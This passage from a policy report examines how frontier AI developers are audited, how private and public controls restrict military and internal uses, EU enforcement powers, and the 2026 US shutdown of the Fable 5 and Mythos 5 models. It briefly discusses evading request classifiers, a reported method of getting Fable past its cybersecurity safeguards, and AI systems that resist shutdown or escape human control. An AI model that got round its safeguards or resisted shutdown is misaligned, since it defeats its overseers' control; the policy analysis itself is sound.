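An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses or registers to check developers. Under the June draft, these organisations would check that a developer followed its own safety plan and judge whether the plan was good enough. They could also refer violations to the Attorney General. An embedded evaluator could watch a training run from inside the company as it happened.

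| Evaluator | Who chooses and pays | Access | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification organisation, June draft in Congress | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | "Sufficient" access to company materials | A report to CAISI and possibly a referral for prosecution or a lawsuit |
| Embedded government evaluator, SAFE AI Act draft | The government | From inside the company, before internal use as well as release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or order a halt |
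| Expert appointed under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Up to everything the developer's employees can reach | The Commission can demand safeguards, withdraw the model from the market or impose a fine |

To stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests rotating the auditors or having someone else select them. The June draft makes the problem somewhat worse by shielding verification organisations from claims for losses caused by the models they have audited. Without the shield, few firms would audit a frontier model, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But when an auditor depends on the developer for fees and is protected from lawsuits, its main risk is losing its licence. CAISI could revoke the licence for a serious failure of independence, but it would first have to discover the failure.

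A simple remedy would be for CAISI to collect the money for audits and assign the auditors, so that a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business. The draft already lets CAISI charge fees to large developers. If five developers each needed a $4 million audit every year, the total would be $20 million a year, which is trivial for the companies.

Good evaluators are scarce, and many of them already work with the companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. Such ties count against an expert but are not automatically disqualifying. This flexibility is probably necessary. METR, for example, assessed Anthropic in the autumn and also has a contract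 to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control.

Access matters as much as independence. Outside evaluators who rely on a developer's goodwill report inconsistent access that lasts days rather than weeks, according to Schwab and colleagues. METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company could redact what METR published. The EU's rules are much stronger on paper. The Commission can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. It can also make the developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot study the test questions and train the model to pass.

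Embedded evaluators would be best placed to catch evasions that outsiders miss. If Tarn, the hypothetical laboratory, relabelled its AI researchers as "product engineers", an auditor reading a spreadsheet six months later might accept the label, while an embedded evaluator could ask what the agents had done that morning. But evaluators who share an office with the engineers may come to see things their way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, so it moves them after seven years at most. An AI regulator might need to rotate its evaluators much sooner, because a frontier developer can train several models in a year.

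### Enforcing a contract against the government

Suppose the developer does learn that the analyst is tracking protesters. If it has an ordinary federal contract, its next step under the Contract Disputes Act is to submit a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. If the officer rejects the claim, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Meanwhile, it generally has to keep supplying the model. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) quotes the duty to "proceed diligently with performance of the contract" and explains that the government needs its suppliers to support the mission during a dispute.

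The basic version of this duty covers disputes that another clause of the contract could resolve, such as a dispute over a termination or a change to the work. A developer might argue that a dispute over a forbidden use is of a different kind, so the developer may stop performing at once. If it stopped and then lost that argument, it would itself be in breach.

Tillipman notes that these disputes can take months or years and that the remedy is usually money. Money is a poor remedy here because the Pentagon paid its bill in full, so the developer has lost little or nothing that a court could measure. The protesters have lost a great deal, but they are not parties to the contract, so they could not claim under it. If they ever found out, they might sue the government under public law for violating their constitutional rights.

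Tillipman points out that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to "other transaction" agreements such as Anthropic's. The parties can copy the usual dispute procedure into the agreement or write their own, and each side has only the remedies the agreement includes. A developer could in principle negotiate terms that require the department to give its logs to a cleared arbitrator within 48 hours of a complaint, and that suspend the unit's access until the arbitrator rules. But a department that demands "any lawful use" is unlikely to sign such a clause, and a developer that forgot to ask for one could be worse off than under an ordinary contract.

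The developer could also ask a judge to stop the tracking. When the federal government breaks a contract, American courts generally award money rather than order it to perform. They are especially reluctant to interfere with the military. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had placed on the Navy's use of sonar near whales, giving great weight to officers' judgement that the limits would harm training. That case concerned an exercise, and the government's argument would be stronger for an operation under way. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in April 2026, when it declined to suspend Anthropic's designation during an active conflict.

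The developer's last resort is to end the contract. Tillipman points out that this withdraws the technology but doesn't address what the government did with it while the contract was in force. If the tracking ran from March to June, the agency would still have its files on the protesters in July and could continue with another supplier's model. If the developer had delivered a copy of its model, it would also need the department's cooperation to remove it. The government can end an ordinary contract at its own convenience, so its threat to walk away is much more credible than the developer's.

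### Blocking a use as it happens

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can avoid most of these difficulties. It can refuse the analyst's request within a second, before the tracking starts and without asking a judge. OpenAI says it has this kind of control at the Pentagon. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, suggests that this control could restrict the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic sought, even though the text of OpenAI's contract permits more. The ability to block a use beforehand is the best argument for private limits, because a lawsuit or fine can't undo a use that has already happened.

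The simplest controls, such as giving the National Security Agency no account, work best. A classifier that judges individual requests makes mistakes. Suppose the military sends 10 million requests a month, of which 100 break the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks one lawful request in 1,000 would block 95 forbidden requests and about 10,000 lawful ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocked would be lawful. Staff with security clearances could review every blocked request at two minutes each in about 340 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs, but an officer in a hurry might not be able to wait.

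A classifier also cannot detect a purpose that isn't evident from the request. An analyst who asks where a phone was last week may be looking for a kidnapped soldier or a protester. The purpose might be clearer if an agent has access to the whole case file, but an agency could obscure it by dividing the work into pieces that each look innocent.

Congress could require filters and sealed logs on military systems and let the inspector general check both. These controls would then not depend on the department's goodwill, and it would have to keep the filter no matter which supplier it chose.

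Technical controls are much less effective at restricting a developer's own research, since the company could remove the block whenever it liked. An outsider would have to hold the logs or control the block. Researchers are developing hardware and cryptographic methods that could verify how much computation a training run used without revealing the model. These could help enforce a cap on computation, but would not show who had designed the run.

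### Orders and fines in the European Union

The European Union has the most developed public powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It normally starts with technical discussions with developers rather than a penalty, and uses its formal powers if those discussions fail. The AI Office calls the discussions its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

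The European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission's *Article 92* lets it test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the test raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can also tell the developer to restrict the model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. A developer may instead offer its own safeguards, which the Commission can make binding.

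The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be evidence that on its face shows a breach, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures are much closer to a halt order than anything a supplier can get under the Contract Disputes Act.

The power to withdraw a model from the market is least useful when the model was never for sale. If a developer in California used a private model to design its successor, the Commission could keep the successor out of Europe, but it could stop the research only by demanding safeguards, and only if the Act covers internal models. The Commission also cannot switch off a computer in California, so it depends on the company wanting to keep its European customers.

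The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion, while one with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A developer can be fined only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies if it refuses access to a model or gives misleading information, because otherwise a company with a dangerous model would have a strong reason to hide it.

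Even the largest fine might not deter a company in a close race. If the company with €40 billion in turnover broke a rule and gained a lead over its rivals worth €3 billion, it would still be €1.8 billion ahead after paying the €1.2 billion fine. Losing the European market would cost it much more. If it made a fifth of its sales there, it would lose €8 billion in sales a year.

The summer's testing accidents show how long the process can take. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November. That was 18 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. By early December it had not opened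 formal proceedings or imposed a penalty.

The Commission normally moves at that pace. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after that law's main duties began, but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously. The same could happen with AI developers, but a loss of control over an AI system would be harder to correct after a year of argument than a platform's advertising rules.

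### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit, and how they would know

Few other governments have comparable powers. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They left out all military and national security rules, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They found 101 documents and coded the relevant sections from the original texts, with some help from AI. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no rule, and outside experts checked the results.

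The researchers found 127 prohibitions. Ninety prohibit a use, 24 prohibit a capability, and 13 prohibit a harmful outcome however it comes about. About half of the 90 prohibitions on uses are in binding law, and about half specify some way to detect a breach. Depending on how much these halves overlap, anywhere from none to about 45 could meet both conditions.

The 24 capability-based prohibitions are weaker. Only about five are binding, and about two fifths name a means of detection. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24. One might hope that these prohibitions would be stronger, because a regulator can test for a capability before release. None of the prohibitions states how capable a system must be before the ban applies, so an inspector who ran a test would have no threshold to compare the result with.

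Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not mention detection. Most of the others leave detection to the company or agency bound by the rule, or do not name anyone. Only about eight name a separate monitor, such as the police and sector regulators in Taiwan. Absolute bans do worst, with 27 of 39 giving no means of detection.

That last figure is less damning than it looks. Laws against theft do not specify how the police will find thieves either, because victims usually report the crime. A ban on sexual deepfakes can also rely on victims' reports, but a ban on systems that resist shutdown cannot, because there may be no victim until a system resists, and by then a complaint may be too late.

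The study measures what the documents require, not what officials do, so it could miss an active regulator with a vague mandate or count a detailed rule that nobody enforces. Its categories also draw on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. Neither limitation accounts for its finding that eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that tests AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced testers, but it examines models that companies choose to submit. If it found that one of them could escape human control, it could only publish the result and ask the company to wait.

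## Can governments act fast enough and be trusted with the power?

Britain's AI Security Institute would need a statute before it could stop a model it found dangerous. Critics of public rules object that legislatures are too slow to keep up with AI and that officials may use their powers against companies they dislike. Events in the United States in 2026 provided evidence for both objections. Congress passed none of its main AI bills, and the Commerce Department forced two of the world's most advanced models offline in one evening.

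### How long legislation takes

The draft AI legislation that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte complained at a conference about a "frustratingly slow process". House Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and he can veto bills until January 2029.

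Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December. By the start of that month, Trahan had rewritten the safety bill without him, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Sponsors must start again with any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Democrats who take over then have not yet agreed on who should handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel in order to protect their own committees' authority.

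A law can take effect long after it passes. Hashim and colleagues say time is the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028. By then Tarn, the hypothetical laboratory that builds a model every 120 days, would have finished four more models, and each could have helped to build the next.

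The European Union took longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled to modify" it to deal with generative models. The Commission could enforce the rules for those models from August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. Negotiation took a little over three of those years, and the phase-in took the other two. The conditions for high-risk uses will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, unless the EU postpones them again.

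Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because an agency has to hire people who can test a frontier model and then write standards for them to use. Bullock argues that a government cannot build this expertise in days or even months, and gives this as a reason to pass a law early. Congress can act quickly after a shock, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, but Americans argued for years about the surveillance powers in that law.

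### Letting an agency change the numbers

A legislature can save time later by writing a prohibition into law and letting an agency adjust the thresholds. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does some of this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and gives a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write the main rules. That official could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but the bill gives no power to lower them. If a better training method produced a model as dangerous as those covered with only 3 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

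Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes the opposite. A regulator could raise its safety standards but never lower them below a level already set. This would stop the regulator from weakening the standards to please the industry, but it could also make a useless test very hard to drop.

American courts have made it riskier for Congress to leave details to an agency. For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still respect an agency's choice where Congress has clearly given the agency the power to choose. Suppose a law makes developers wait "a reasonable time" before using a new model for AI research, and CAISI sets the period at 120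 days. A court could decide that a reasonable time is shorter. If the law let CAISI choose any period from 60 to 180 days, the court would mainly check that the agency had explained its choice.

Under a related doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. The Court relied on it in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power stations. The doctrine could matter if CAISI used the SAFE AI Act's wording on "levels of meaningful human oversight" to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would probably sue, and a judge might doubt that the word "levels" gave clear permission for a ban. Bullock had a similar worry about enforcing audits under the June draft, and wanted the statute to grant that power explicitly so that the agency would not have to piece it together from general wording.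 It is therefore safer for Congress to let an agency set a number of days or operations than to let it decide whether to prohibit an activity altogether.

A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them, which often takes a year or more. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from some of these steps, but outsiders would then have fewer chances to point out mistakes before a rule took effect.

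### Emergency powers and expiry dates

The SAFE AI Act would deal with part of the 18-month gap by letting the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately. But the secretary could then stop a model long before the government had to have standards for judging one. Officials would have the most discretion before those standards existed, because companies and courts would have little to check their decisions against.

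The July FRONTIER Act would limit each order more tightly. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could get a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

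Legislators can put a sunset clause, or expiry date, on a whole law too. The June draft's audit and transparency duties would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast. A sunset clause makes legislators review rules they wrote for older technology, but it also lets a law lapse because of gridlock. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Intelligence agencies could fall back on existing certifications that run until March 2027. An AI regulator might have no such fallback, and a company could escape its duties just by delaying the renewal vote.

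A sunset clause also works badly when a law's duties start late. If a law lasted three years and its main duties began after 18 months, those duties would be in force for only 18 months. Expiry dates make more sense for emergency orders, because the restrictions on a company then end unless officials act.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the day Section 702 lapsed, the administration acted against Anthropic without any new law. Officials had been worried since April, when the company announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House drafted an executive order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. According to an article in Lawfare, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.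 One concern was that voluntary review could become licensing.

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order that cut the period of early government access from 90 days to 30. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created one through this order anyway, because it invoked no statute that allowed him to.

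Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

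The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but press reports gave some of the government's reasons. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. If criminals had learned the same method, they could have used it while officials were still holding hearings. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

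Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new model. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported its view of the danger in an open letter. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the company or the government was right.

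The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners from every country. American export law also restricts the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But a French engineer in Boston who asks Fable to fix her code receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code.

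The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. But the department's rules don't treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

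Commerce exempted some "trusted partners" on 26 June and lifted the controls at the end of the month. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained available only to approved American institutions. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Other developers therefore had no official account of what had triggered the order or how a similar one could be lifted.

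### Licensing in practice

The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto licensing system" in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created it, but that after watching Anthropic lose its product, a company could hardly treat a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

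The description fits those two releases well, although they are not much evidence of how the administration treats every developer. The motive is harder to establish. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials wanted to hurt Anthropic, which they had been fighting since it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. The request to OpenAI, which had accepted "any lawful use", suggests that security was at least part of the reason. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether the models, the companies' willingness to cooperate or the feud explains why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

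The administration finished its voluntary framework by the beginning of August and told a handful of companies that the text would stay unpublished, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Developers who missed the briefing had little reason to volunteer for a process they knew almost nothing about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither side has to publish the results of a review or disclose who took part. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, as Britain's AI Security Institute needs them to do.

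Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages and included the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government claimed exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents.

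The White House had earlier argued that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to hide test questions, but not to hide how long a review may last or how a company can challenge the result.

### Safeguards against misuse

| Safeguard | Likely effect on the June order | Main cost |
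|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic could have compared the reported flaw with a stated threshold | Criteria go out of date, and detailed ones help people evade them |
| Court order before a halt | Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence and legal authority first | A dangerous model stays in use until the judge rules |
| Finding by an independent agency | Commerce could not have acted on its own assessment | Voters have less control over an agency that makes bad decisions |
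| Fast appeal after a halt | Commerce would have had to justify the order within days | A safe model stays off until the appeal succeeds |
| Expiry after 30 or 45 days | None, because the shutdown lasted 19 days | A real danger may outlast the order |

The Atlantic Council wants published criteria to distinguish a flaw that the developer can patch from a national security emergency. Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about which of the two they faced. Written criteria might not have settled the argument, but officials would have had to explain why a flaw in one model justified shutting it down for everyone.

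Anthropic's AEGIS draft would require a court order before the government acts, whereas FRONTIER would let the secretary act first and face a hearing afterwards. If either process took a week, waiting for the court could leave a dangerous model running for that week, and acting first could keep a safe one offline. A company can survive losing a week's sales more easily than a hospital can survive a serious cyberattack, so it is better to act first in a real emergency. But the statute should require the hearing within a few days, because an "expedited" one could still take weeks. Export law gives companies much less protection, since it exempts most decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and court review.

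Independence may be the hardest safeguard to provide. The Atlantic Council proposes letting Commerce's export office restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, but CAISI is a weak check on officials who can silence it so easily. The White House asked its new head to resign within days of his starting work in April, and in June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

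In July the administration considered a separate regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress could also give an agency's head a fixed term, but in recent years the Supreme Court has strengthened presidents' power to dismiss such officials.

Officials can also misuse power by favouring their friends. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other. Courts can review an order, but they have none to review if officials leave a favoured developer alone. FRONTIER partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, enforce developers' reporting and audit duties.

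### Whether the episode counts against public rules

A bill that grants emergency powers with a vague trigger and a slow appeal could leave an unpopular company worse off than it is now. Both SAFE and FRONTIER would give such powers to the Commerce Secretary, whose department sent the June letter. Opponents of that letter could challenge it in court because its legal basis was doubtful, and a statute would remove that doubt.

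But the June order did not depend on any AI statute, so defeating the bills would not have prevented it and would not prevent another. Anthropic could not have protected itself by following release rules, because the government had not published any. Even so, the company said in its statement that it supported a government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

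The episode is therefore better evidence against government power without rules than against public rules. It also shows the danger of bills that add a new power and leave the old ones untouched. FRONTIER's July version is meant to avoid this by making its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still use export law again by describing the same order as a measure against foreign military intelligence, as the June letter did. Congress would have to amend the export law itself to prevent that, for example by stating that answering a user's question does not export the model.
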